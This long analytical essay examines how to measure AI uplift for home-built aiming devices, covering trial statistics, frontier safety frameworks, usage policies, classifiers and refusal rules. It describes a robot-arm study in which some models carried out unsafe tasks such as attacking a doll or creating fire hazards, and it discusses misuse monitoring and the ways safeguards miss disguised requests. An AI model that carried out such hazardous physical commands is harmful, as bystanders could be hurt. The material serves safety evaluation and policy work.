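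The idea is sensible, but that illustration counts a proxy as "valid" if uplift on it has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the real task, and a correlation of 0.25 would explain only about 6% of the variation. The 18 features that Vaccaro and colleagues offer as an example do not include electronics or manual skill. The validation also calls for measuring uplift on the dangerous task itself. Researchers could instead check whether uplift on the ball robot predicts uplift on other harmless builds, such as a machine that sorts blocks or a model boat that steers to a buoy. A proxy that failed this check would be a poor guide to weapons, while passing would make it more credible, though applying its results to weapons would still be a matter of judgement.

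### How many people

The number of people depends on the smallest difference that the trial must be able to detect. With p₀ for the success rate without the model and p₁ for the rate with it, a standard approximation is:

People per arm ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the model has no effect. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 5% to 15%:

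7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 137

A slightly more exact formula gives about 140 people per arm, or 420 for three arms. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 435 per arm, so halving the difference roughly triples the size of the trial. The starting rate also matters, since detecting a ten-point rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 per arm.

Recent proposals would make the trial even larger. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. The guidelines for AI trials recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 before anyone announces a new effect, because early false positives set bad precedents.

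| Standard | From 5% to 15% | From 5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% power, 5% test | 140 per arm | 435 per arm |
| 95% power, 5% test | 230 per arm | 720 per arm |
| 80% power, 0.5% test | 240 per arm | 740 per arm |
| 95% power, 0.5% test | 355 per arm | 1,100 per arm |

Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument for a safety decision, because a missed effect can leave a dangerous product on sale, while a false alarm leads to some unnecessary safeguards and another trial. If the budget allows 230 people per arm, it is better to use that sample to increase power than to set a stricter significance threshold.

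Romero-Severson and colleagues, who prefer description to hypothesis tests, suggest a rule of thumb for the minimum number of people who should have the model: one divided by the chance that an attacker would stop using it after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the trial needs at least 100 people with the model. But if each person had a 1% chance of succeeding, a group of 100 would still contain no successes 37% of the time. Detailed observation is valuable, and a trial large enough to estimate a rate can include it.

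### When people work in teams

Real builders often work together, and randomizing whole teams also stops people with the model from passing on its advice to teammates without it. The price is a larger trial. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, gives the factor by which the number of people must grow, where m is now the size of a team and ρ the correlation between teammates' results. Suppose that people sit in teams of four and share ideas, but each builds a robot, and that ρ is 0.2:

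1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

With teams of four, the trial needs 224 people (56 teams) per arm instead of 140 people. If each team builds a single robot, all four members share one result, so the correlation between teammates' results (ρ) is 1 and the design effect is 4. The trial then needs 560 people (140 teams) per arm. Project Fetch had one team per arm.

### Why a small null result is not reassuring

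Suppose a company runs the trial with only 20 people per arm, and the model triples the success rate, from 5% to 15%. A standard exact test would detect the difference about 7% of the time, so about 93% of the time the company would find "no significant difference" with a model that adds 100 successful builders per 1,000 attempts.

If one person in each arm succeeded, the observed uplift would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19 percentage points worse with the model to 19 points better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore recommends that reports state what an uplift study does and does not have the power to show.

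A company that wants to claim its model is safe should have to demonstrate it. Before the trial, someone sets Δ, the largest tolerable uplift. The trial supports the claim only if the whole 95% interval for the uplift lies below Δ. If the whole interval lies above Δ, the model exceeds the limit, and if the interval contains Δ, the result is inconclusive. Medical researchers use a similar test to check whether a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one.

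The number of participants needed depends on the gap between Δ and the true uplift. The table assumes that 5% of participants succeed without the model and that the trial should have an 80% chance of demonstrating safety.

| Tolerated uplift | True uplift | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | 75 |
| 5 points | 0 | 300 |
| 5 points | 2 points | 980 |

Showing that a slightly helpful model is within a strict limit therefore takes a very large trial. Companies may complain, but the alternative is to treat a model as safe without knowing whether it is.

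*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biology trials with experts gave a ratio of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the pre-registered threshold of 2. Vaccaro and colleagues list that trial's sample size as "not provided". Unless the trial was very large, a result of 1.97 is compatible with a true ratio above 2, so it is weak evidence that the true ratio is below the threshold.

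Choosing Δ is a political decision that statistics cannot settle, and a government would be a better judge of it than the company whose product is being tested. A Δ of five percentage points would mean five extra devices a year if 100 people try to build one each year, and 100 if 2,000 try.

### Two proposals from 2026

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of harmful uplift. Four gave no sample size, and only one released its data. To make such studies comparable, they propose using the three conditions (people alone, AI alone and both together), a common ratio, and protocols filed in advance with government AI institutes. The institutes would review the methods before data collection begins and keep sensitive protocols in a restricted archive. Researchers would also decide beforehand how much training, extra software and computing time participants get, since all of these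 can raise uplift.

The suggested smallest effect of concern, a fivefold rise in the success rate, would be a poor choice for hardware. If 5% of people succeed unaided, a fivefold rise means 25%. A trial with about 80 people per arm would detect that rise 95% of the time, but it would miss a rise from 5% to 15% a little under half the time.

Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, designed their threshold exceedance framework for companies that have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It requires researchers to settle in advance who counts as a non-expert, what an attack plan must cover, and how much better plans made with the model must be. The improvement must be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures, and at least 10% of the scale.

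They applied it to 527 people planning attacks on paper, in three groups. The first group planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it on another. The second planned once without it, and the third planned once with it. This separates two kinds of help:

- **Generative uplift** is the benefit of having the model from the start. It is the difference between the third group's plans and the first-day plans of the other two.
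- **Revisionist uplift** is the benefit of using the model to improve existing work. It is the change in the first group's plans between the two days.

In at least one of the four domains, the two moved significantly in opposite directions, so testing only one could have been misleading. But nobody in the study revised a plan without the model. Most people would improve a plan if they had four hours, the length of the second session, so the revisionist figure probably includes some improvement they would have made without the model.

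The distinction may matter more for hardware than for plans, because fixing a half-built machine that does not work is a different problem from starting from nothing. Smith was stuck with a machine that did not work for months. The ball trial could measure how much the model helps with each problem. After eight weeks, roughly 133 of the 140 people in the internet-only arm would have a robot that failed. The researchers could randomly give half of them the model for two more weeks while the rest continued without it. Random assignment would make the comparison fair, but with so few people it would reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 5% to a little over 20%.

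Their rule for declaring a breach is lenient towards the model. It requires both kinds of uplift to exceed the threshold, so it would clear a model that helps people start from nothing but doesn't help them revise. It would also clear a model that raised an estimated chance of success from 2% to 11%, because the increase is only nine percentage points, even though the chance rose more than fivefold. A safety test should treat either kind of uplift as a breach and look at both the difference and the ratio.

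Another criterion compares the judges' estimates of success with how often known plots led to the use of a weapon. For radiological attacks, the limit was 7%, because three of 42 recorded plots had reached that stage. Three cases are a weak basis for a limit, and no comparable record exists for home-built aiming devices.

The framework's main strength is that Amazon acted when the model exceeded its limit. After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and content filter, then repeated the test and found the model below the limit. The judges did not know which plans had involved the model, but they were grading plans that nobody had carried out. In all four domains they rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level, but only one domain showed a material benefit to users.

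### Keeping up with new models

The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model in the trial's final weeks, and the participants switched to them partway through. A trial of the ball robot would also have to either freeze one version of the model or let it change. Freezing gives a clear result about an out-of-date model, while letting the model change measures the effect of a service that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees found that a model began refusing far more requests after an update, with no way to go back to the old version. Freezing is better for the main comparison, provided that the company agrees to keep the version available.

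Solo tests such as Drone-Bench are quick enough to run on every release. Researchers could have each new model write the software for the ball robot, and use a large jump in its score as the trigger for a new trial with people. Vaccaro and colleagues would go further and predict uplift from benchmark scores with a regression:

Uplift ≈ β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

Each β shows how much the predicted uplift changes with one test's score. Estimating the βs requires more human trials than there are tests in the formula, all on comparable tasks, and no such set of trials exists for hardware. For now, test scores can show when a new trial is urgent, but they can't predict its result.

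METR suggests a "continuous" trial, in which new participants join as new models come out, for periods when decisions need constant evidence. It also notes that occasional trials are an adequate check only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its developer would need the evidence before release.

At the biology trial's cost per participant, a trial with 420 people would cost about $5 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because a robot workshop is cheaper to run than a biology laboratory.

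### Refusals and new skills

As in Project Fetch, the model would have no reason to refuse, so the trial would measure how much it can help when it cooperates. That is the right measure of the help available to someone who disguises their purpose or runs an open-weight model. Researchers should still log every refusal, because a model that becomes more cautious during the trial would appear less capable than it is.

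Because the task is harmless, researchers also don't need to switch off a model's safeguards the way the biology team did. They can test separately, without novices, how the model responds when asked for a weapon.

Some participants, especially those with a mentor, would leave with new skills. Robotics clubs already teach these skills, so a few hundred more hobbyists would add very little risk. A trial in which people built something that fired would add more risk, and the gain in realism would not justify it.

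### Ethics review

American researchers without federal funding may not need formal ethics approval. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend seeking it anyway, partly to make the research legitimate. They also advise against payments large enough to pressure people into taking part. A bonus for success would imitate an attacker's motivation but would also give the control group a reason to cheat, so most of the pay should be for attendance.

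An ethics board mainly protects participants, but the greater risk here is to other people. The biology trial had a separate advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the ethics of publishing and authorised publication. Two of its members represented funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. If a trial could embarrass such companies, it would be better to keep funders off the board that decides what is published.

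Participants should know that the study concerns the risks of AI. They would not have to imagine hurting anyone, unlike the people in Gupta and colleagues' study, who read about an attacker's life and motives and planned from his point of view.

### What to publish

Any report should give the eligibility rules, the model version, the time allowed, how many people dropped out, and the success rate in each arm with its confidence interval. Readers cannot judge the result without these details, and publishing them would not help anyone build anything. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that published summaries often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week.

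The researchers should withhold from the public the chat records, the participants' designs and code, and any detailed account of which advice helped participants fix which fault. Together, these would amount to a tested manual, part of which would apply to weapons. Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access as a compromise, in which the public gets the results and approved reviewers get the rest. The reviewers could rerun the analysis and check that it matches the preregistered plan.

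The argument against publishing even the headline figure is that news of a model tripling the success rate could raise the number of people who try, which is a term in the earlier formula. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this "attention hazard" in their study of biology novices. They published because concealing the evidence would leave governments and companies unable to prepare.

Their argument is stronger for hardware than for biology. Journalists and hobbyists have been telling the public for years that such machines are easy to build, so a measured success rate of 15% might even discourage people from trying. Secrecy would also distort the evidence, because if companies published only reassuring results, the published average would be too low and readers would learn to treat silence as bad news. The researchers should therefore commit to publishing the main result before they know what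 it is, and allow a delay of perhaps three months for companies to strengthen their safeguards.

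## What safety evaluations and refusal rules should cover

The leading frontier safety frameworks do not list conventional weapons among the main risks to test for, so a company that ran the ball-robot trial would be doing so voluntarily. Anthropic defines conventional weapons as "firearms, missiles, armed drones, bombs, and other munitions", along with the systems that aim and control them. That definition includes automated kinetic targeting hardware unless the device is only a toy.

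### What the frameworks name

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage serious enough to make a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth concerns AI that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. The policy lists "weapons development" as one example of such work, alongside energy, robotics and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests this threshold only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and which could speed up all the other threats.

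The thresholds also differ in whose abilities they concern. For known types of chemical and biological weapon, Anthropic asks whether a model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, which is close to the uplift question. For weapons development, it asks whether a model could do the work of a large team of leading researchers. A model that let thousands of novices build armed turrets might therefore cross none of the four thresholds.

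OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability in its Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It named the same areas in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a statement it published shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has misuse levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hacking, and harmful manipulation.

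The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also seems to leave out conventional weapons, judging by companies' compliance policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet the code and a California law, covers four risks, none of them conventional weapons. Another developer's policy, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), has the same four main categories but also commits the developer to look for other "systemic" risks, those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm. A company could add conventional weapons under a clause like that.

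| Framework | Main risks named | Place of conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | An example of research that AI might automate, with no testing for now |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Not a tracked category |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | CBRN, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Not a misuse category |
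| OpenAI, for EU and Californian rules | Cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Not among the four |

Anthropic's guidance-software tests went beyond what its framework required. The July policy sets no score on such tests that would require the company to add safeguards. Anthropic built its new weapons classifiers after finding people misusing Claude, although model testing is meant to give warning before misuse happens.

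### The case for leaving conventional weapons out

None of the three companies appears to have published an argument specifically about conventional weapons, but one follows from their general principles. Google DeepMind (2025) designed its framework to address risks "in proportion to their severity". Anthropic reserves its policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves other concerns to its usage rules. An engineered disease could kill millions of people, far more than the three killed by the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

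OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The risk from a home-built aiming device fits some of them poorly. It is plausible, and researchers can measure the software part of it. But a single device would probably kill few people, and an attacker could often do as much harm with an ordinary gun or a car, so it is doubtful that much of the risk is new. The deaths would be irreversible, but a company could still tighten its safeguards before a second attack, an opportunity it might not have after someone released a contagious disease.

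Experienced researchers also have limited time for testing, and working on a robot would take them away from biology. Existing laws on murder, firearms and explosives provide some protection, since they apply to anyone who builds or uses such a device, whoever wrote the software.

### The case for testing them

Anthropic is the clearest advocate of testing, even though its framework does not require it. Its Frontier Red Team, which wrote the guidance tests, argues that most modern conflict involves conventional means and that the link between AI and national security "goes far beyond cyber and bio". The team does not expect models' abilities to level off soon, and it wants tests that give early warning, including for work in space and under the sea. Anthropic can also cite the weapons projects its investigators found, which are stronger evidence of intent than companies had when they first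 wrote their frameworks.

Many more people could use this kind of help than could use help with a virus, because a builder needs no laboratory and can practise openly on toys. The harm might come from many small attacks, none of which would look catastrophic by itself. A framework based only on the worst single event would leave out their combined harm.

An invented example shows how much the severity argument can establish. Suppose that each year models cause 20 extra attacks with home-built devices, with three deaths per attack, and create a 1-in-10,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people.

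Conventional: 20 × 3 = 60 expected deaths a year

Pandemic: 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

Based on these figures, biology should get most of the effort. But conventional weapons account for about 6% of the expected deaths, so a company that allocated effort in proportion to severity would devote some to them. A company may also learn more from the first test in a neglected field than from another test in a field that already has many. Nobody knows the real figures, and a large enough pandemic risk would make the conventional share tiny.

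The legal argument is weaker than the one about severity. Companies already test whether their models help people commit murder by disease, which is also illegal. A law against building a weapon may deter a local hobbyist, but it has little effect on someone in another country or on an attacker who expects to die.

Companies should therefore test for conventional weapons, but spend less on these tests than on biology tests and set milder consequences when a model does well. There are precedents for thresholds of different strengths. In its policy, Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may make sense for automated research. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked" capability levels in some fields alongside its "critical" ones. A similar lower level for conventional weapons could require better monitoring and a human trial without delaying a model's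 release.

### What the tests should measure

Companies that use solo software tests to decide when to run a trial with novices should publish the score that would trigger one in advance. Otherwise, they can decide afterwards that a high score does not matter. The solo tests should include some faults that the model learns about only from an untrained person's description. Models in Anthropic's simulator received full flight records, so a model could do well there and still be unable to help someone like Smith.

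Companies also need to test the service people use, with its refusals and classifiers switched on. A model may give an attacker much less help when these safeguards work than in a trial where it always cooperates, and companies can measure the difference only by testing both versions.

Safety evaluations should separately test whether a model can work out a person's location, because an attacker with a short-range device has to know where a particular victim will be. Anthropic tested this ability alongside the guidance software. Given 6,000 outdoor photographs and no search tools, Mythos Preview located about 24% of them to within a kilometre. In a second test, six models tried to work out where people lived from a week of their posts. For 8% of the users, at least one model reliably came within a kilometre, though Anthropic attributed about a sixth of those successes to luck.

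A model's help with locating people is a privacy risk whether or not anyone builds a weapon, because a stalker could use the same help. Combining it with the hardware score would make both results harder to interpret, since a model might be excellent at locating people and useless at robotics. The safeguards for the two problems also have little in common.

### What the usage rules forbid

Usage policies, the rules customers agree to, already cover conventional weapons even where the safety frameworks do not. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, Tangermann quotes a spokesperson who said that OpenAI forbids customers to "develop or use weapons" with its services or to automate certain systems that can affect personal safety. Anthropic prohibits weapons design and development.

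OpenAI's wording is broader in one respect, because it also covers some machines that can affect someone's safety without being weapons. A novice who built a heavy robot that chased people for fun might break the part of the rule about personal safety without breaking the part about weapons. But the word "certain" leaves OpenAI to decide which machines count, and a rescue robot affects personal safety too.

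Companies with these rules may still accept military work. Tangermann reports that OpenAI removed language from its policies the year before the rifle story, in effect allowing military uses, and announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence-technology company, a month before the story. He notes that STS 3D, the engineer in the rifle story, seemed to have no military connection. Whether a company agrees to help may depend as much on who is asking as on what they want to build.

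### How companies enforce them

OpenAI said it had "proactively" identified STS 3D's violation and told him to stop before Tangermann's site, Futurism, contacted the company. The video was already spreading online, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI noticed something odd in his use of its service or just saw the video. Either way, the machine already worked, and cutting off his access removed only its ability to understand speech.

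A classifier can act before the model answers. Anthropic's new classifiers screen for requests related to weapons development and high-yield explosives. Anthropic says they "will be imperfect" because the underlying engineering has so many harmless uses, but argues that it is better to start with something and improve it. That is reasonable if the company measures the improvement. No error rates for these classifiers appear to be public, so nobody outside Anthropic can judge how many weapons projects they miss or how many robotics students they block.

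When Anthropic investigated a surveillance case involving two Iranian groups, it found that Claude had refused explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but that its safeguards let through many requests for the software behind the surveillance. A model that refuses requests with an obviously harmful purpose may still help build the tool when the request doesn't reveal that purpose. The same problem arises more often with aiming hardware, because most of its software has an innocent use.

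*Artificial Intelligence*, released by the US Government Accountability Office in November 2026, describes a wider test in which all four popular chatbots the agency tried gave feasible help with planning attacks.

### When the model moves the robot

Refusals matter differently when a model controls a machine directly. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet and colleagues gave six models control of a pair of real robot arms and told them to do four unsafe tasks, with 20 trials for each model and task. One task was to attack a baby doll with a knife. The other three involved household objects and could have started a fire or otherwise endangered people in the room. The models had a tool for giving up and stating why, so they didn't have to improvise a way to refuse.

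Four of the six models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) refused to attack the doll in most trials, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. On each of the other three tasks, no model refused more than once in 20 trials (5%).

Each model had few trials per task, and one refusal in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 25%. But the difference in refusal rates is large and appears in several companies' models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A fire could hurt someone and stabbing a doll could not, so the models seem to have responded more to the target's human shape than to the danger.

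A refusal rate cannot show whether a model that went ahead failed to detect the hazard or detected it and complied anyway. These faults need different remedies, since improving a model's knowledge of household dangers would not fix the second. Leet and colleagues designed their software so that researchers can score refusals separately from attempts to reduce the harm, which could help distinguish the two.

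The study also did not ask the models to help build anything, so it is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to novices' requests. If models react mainly to a human shape, they may refuse to help make a machine aim at people but agree to help make it aim at a ball, although much of the software would be the same. Researchers could test this with pairs of requests that differ only in the purpose or the final step. One request in each pair should be clearly harmless, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score despite being useless to a robotics class.

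Leet and colleagues used another safeguard that did not depend on the model's judgement, a separate program that checked each command and kept the arms within their operating limits. Manufacturers of finished robots and drones could build in similar limits, but a person who builds a machine at home decides what limits it has.

### Following a ball is ordinary robotics

A camera that keeps a football in view, a drone that films a skier and a turret that tracks an intruder all find something, predict where it will go and turn towards it. Only the purpose, or what the device does once aimed, makes one of them a weapon. A chatbot is usually given only part of the project's details and can't inspect the machine.

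A rule against helping with tracking software would block a great deal of ordinary engineering and achieve little, because hobbyists have had working tracking programs since at least 2012. A rule that refused only open requests for a weapon would stop only people who stated their purpose. Companies have to choose a rule between these extremes, and there are four main options.

| Basis for refusing | Weapons work it misses | Harmless work it blocks |
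|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | People who lie, say nothing or do not know the real purpose | Hobbyists who call a toy a "sentry gun" |
| The firing or release stage | Machines that strike by collision, and builders who need no help with the last stage | School robots that throw balls, and rescue drones that drop supplies |
| Combinations of requests over time | Projects that use several services or continue offline | Rescue teams and students who work on many parts of a robot |
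| Who the user is | Approved users who misuse their access | Beginners and hobbyists with no institution behind them |

#### Stated intent

A model should refuse to help with any part of the machine if the user says he wants to hurt someone. This rule blocks few harmless users, and it catches some of the people most likely to act impulsively. But it depends on the user's honesty, and even an honest user may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A freelancer who writes one part of a drone's software for a distant client could be in the same position.

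#### The firing or release stage

This is the best rule for a model to apply to a single request, because it permits most robotics work. The model could help someone build a robot that follows a ball, but not one that shoots at people. The rule would also have blocked help for the Illinois students, whose machine fired plastic pellets at cardboard, and for the secondary-school teams whose robots threw balls into goals. An exception for projectiles too light to injure anyone would allow most such projects, although the model would have to rely on the user's description of what the machine fires.

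For some machines, the final stage is hard to separate from the rest. Wenus and Lukoszko's drone had nothing to fire, but a heavier version would have been dangerous to the people it chased. For such machines, the rule has to treat deliberately hitting a person as the final stage, even if the code looks like ordinary steering. A rescue drone needs to approach people without hitting them, so its developers should rarely need help steering it into someone.

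#### Combinations of requests

Some projects look harmless when each request is viewed separately, as Anthropic noted about the Moscow procurement manager. A system that examines a series of conversations could detect when someone has asked for help with finding people, approaching them and releasing something. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for stronger safeguards included similar, slower monitoring, in which a simple model scans conversations and a more capable one examines anything suspicious.

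However, a search-and-rescue team might ask for the same combination. Since false matches are likely, a suspicious pattern should lead to a review by a person who can ask what the project is for, rather than an automatic ban. Monitoring over time also requires the company to keep conversations, or at least summaries of them, and read them for signs of wrongdoing, which customers with good reasons for confidentiality may object to.

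#### Who the user is

A Ukrainian company that writes guidance software for its own army would break almost any rule based on the content of its requests. Its code might look much like that of the Russian freelancers with the drone swarm. Separating the two requires knowing who the user is and judging which army deserves help.

Anthropic's 2024 plans included vetting partners for trustworthiness and for the benefit of their planned work, then adjusting the safeguards for those who passed. Its current policy provides for exemptions of this kind in chemistry and biology. Under similar vetting for hardware, universities and established rescue organisations would probably pass easily, but a 15-year-old who builds robots in a garage would not. Vetting should therefore be required for sensitive help but not for ordinary robotics.

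Vetting also checks an account rather than the person using it. In one of its biology cases, Anthropic found a single account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Eight of the Russian drone team's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, so a check of past behaviour might well have cleared those eight.

### Most alarms will be false

Even an accurate filter will mostly flag harmless people if weapons builders are rare. Suppose a million people ask for help with robotics in a year and 100 of them are building weapons. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The second row of the table shows what happens if the company acts only when two such filters agree, assuming their errors are independent.

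| Rule | Weapons builders flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flagged users building weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two filters must agree | 81 | 100 | 45% |

With one filter, more than 99 of every 100 flagged people have done nothing wrong. Banning them would be unfair at that rate, but asking what the machine is for might be acceptable. If two filters must both flag a user, the company misses nine more weapons builders but spares nearly 9,900 harmless users. The gain would be smaller in practice because real filters tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a school team that mentions a launcher also mentions a target.

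The response should match the strength of the evidence of misuse. By default, a model should help with sensing and tracking, but it should decline to help with firing when the machine could injure someone. If several requests together suggest misuse, a human should review them, and only strong evidence should lead to a ban. Companies should publish how often harmless users lose access and let them appeal, since a student who gets no explanation cannot correct the mistake.

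### "Open-weight models make refusals futile"

This objection is partly right, because a person Claude refuses can use a model that nobody supervises. The value of a refusal depends on how much worse that alternative is and how many people switch to it.

As an invented example, suppose that a commercial model raises novices' chance of success by ten percentage points and that its safeguards stop 80% of the people who want a weapon. The open-weight model raises the chance by either six points or ten. If everyone whom the safeguards stop switches to the weaker open-weight model, the average uplift is:

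0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 points

The table compares this with a case in which half of those people carry on with the internet alone.

| Uplift from the open-weight model | Everyone turned away switches to it | Half switch and half use only the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 points | 10 points | 6 points |

Refusals are futile only in the bottom left cell, where the free model is just as good and everybody switches to it. Skilled users are probably closer to the top left cell at present, because Kimi K3 trailed the best Claude models on most of the guidance tests. Beginners may be closer to the right-hand column, though companies that host open-weight models on ordinary websites make switching easier.

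Nobody appears to have measured what novices do after a refusal. Researchers could study this with the harmless robot by having the service refuse to help a randomly chosen group with one stage. They would then record who stops, who turns to tutorials and who finds another model. Participants would have to agree in advance that the service might withhold help.

Refusals can also make a weapons builder harder to catch. If he switches to a model on his own computer, the company can no longer see what he is doing, and its investigators lose the chance to warn the authorities. In a few serious cases, watching an account for a while may be more useful than blocking it at once, but the company would be giving a dangerous person more help in the meantime, so it should leave that decision to the police.

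Developers of open-weight models cannot add a classifier to copies that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for them than for companies that can change their safeguards later.

### "Control the guns, explosives and drones instead"

A tracking program cannot injure anyone until somebody connects it to a machine. Controls on physical goods apply no matter which model a person used, and they do not require a company to read private conversations. They also apply at the stage where novices seem to struggle most. Anthropic calls for research on whether models help people overcome limits on materials and equipment.

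This is a good argument for keeping strong controls on firearms and explosives. Few people need explosives for a hobby, and sellers can check buyers. It is a weaker argument for dropping refusals, because where guns are easy to buy, gun laws will not stop someone from mounting a gun on a machine, and most of the electronics in an aiming device are also in toys and cameras. Models can also weaken controls on goods, as when the Moscow procurement manager used Claude to get around export controls. Refusals and controls on goods fail in different ways, which is a reason to have both.

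Rules are harder to set for drones than for explosives because so many people use drones peacefully. In *Drones For Them But Not For Us?*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, Stanley (2026) objects on civil-liberties grounds to the sweeping American ban of December 2025 on foreign-made drones and to new powers for officials and police to seize or bring down drones. The Chinese company DJI had reportedly held about 80% of the American market. Before the ban, the American equivalent of an $800 DJI drone cost three times as much and performed worse. Stanley expects drones to become expensive equipment for police, soldiers and large companies.

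Stanley mainly worries that ordinary people will lose a way of checking on the powerful. He mentions an amateur photographer in Texas whose drone revealed a river of pig's blood flowing from a slaughterhouse, which led to criminal charges. Protesters and journalists also use drones to record the police, and the police could use a vague security power to stop them. Stanley accepts that the security threats are real and that many places should be off limits. But he writes that attacks are extremely rare, and that police officers have told him they can settle almost every illegal flight by finding the pilot and talking to them.

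That record is somewhat reassuring about the drones people have flown so far, but it is a weaker guide to the future because easier software could change who is able to misuse them. Still, the ban certainly burdens photographers and hobbyists, and any protection it gives against home-built weapons is speculative. Its supporters mainly wanted to protect data and help American manufacturers, so its existence is no evidence that banning drones prevents attacks.

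Narrow rules would harm those freedoms less. A government can close the airspace above a crowded stadium, or punish anyone who arms a drone, without making it hard for a student to buy one. Stanley's objections are strongest against powers that treat filming and attacking as the same threat. Controls on firearms and explosives apply to armed drones and also to ground-based turrets, which a general ban on drones would not cover.
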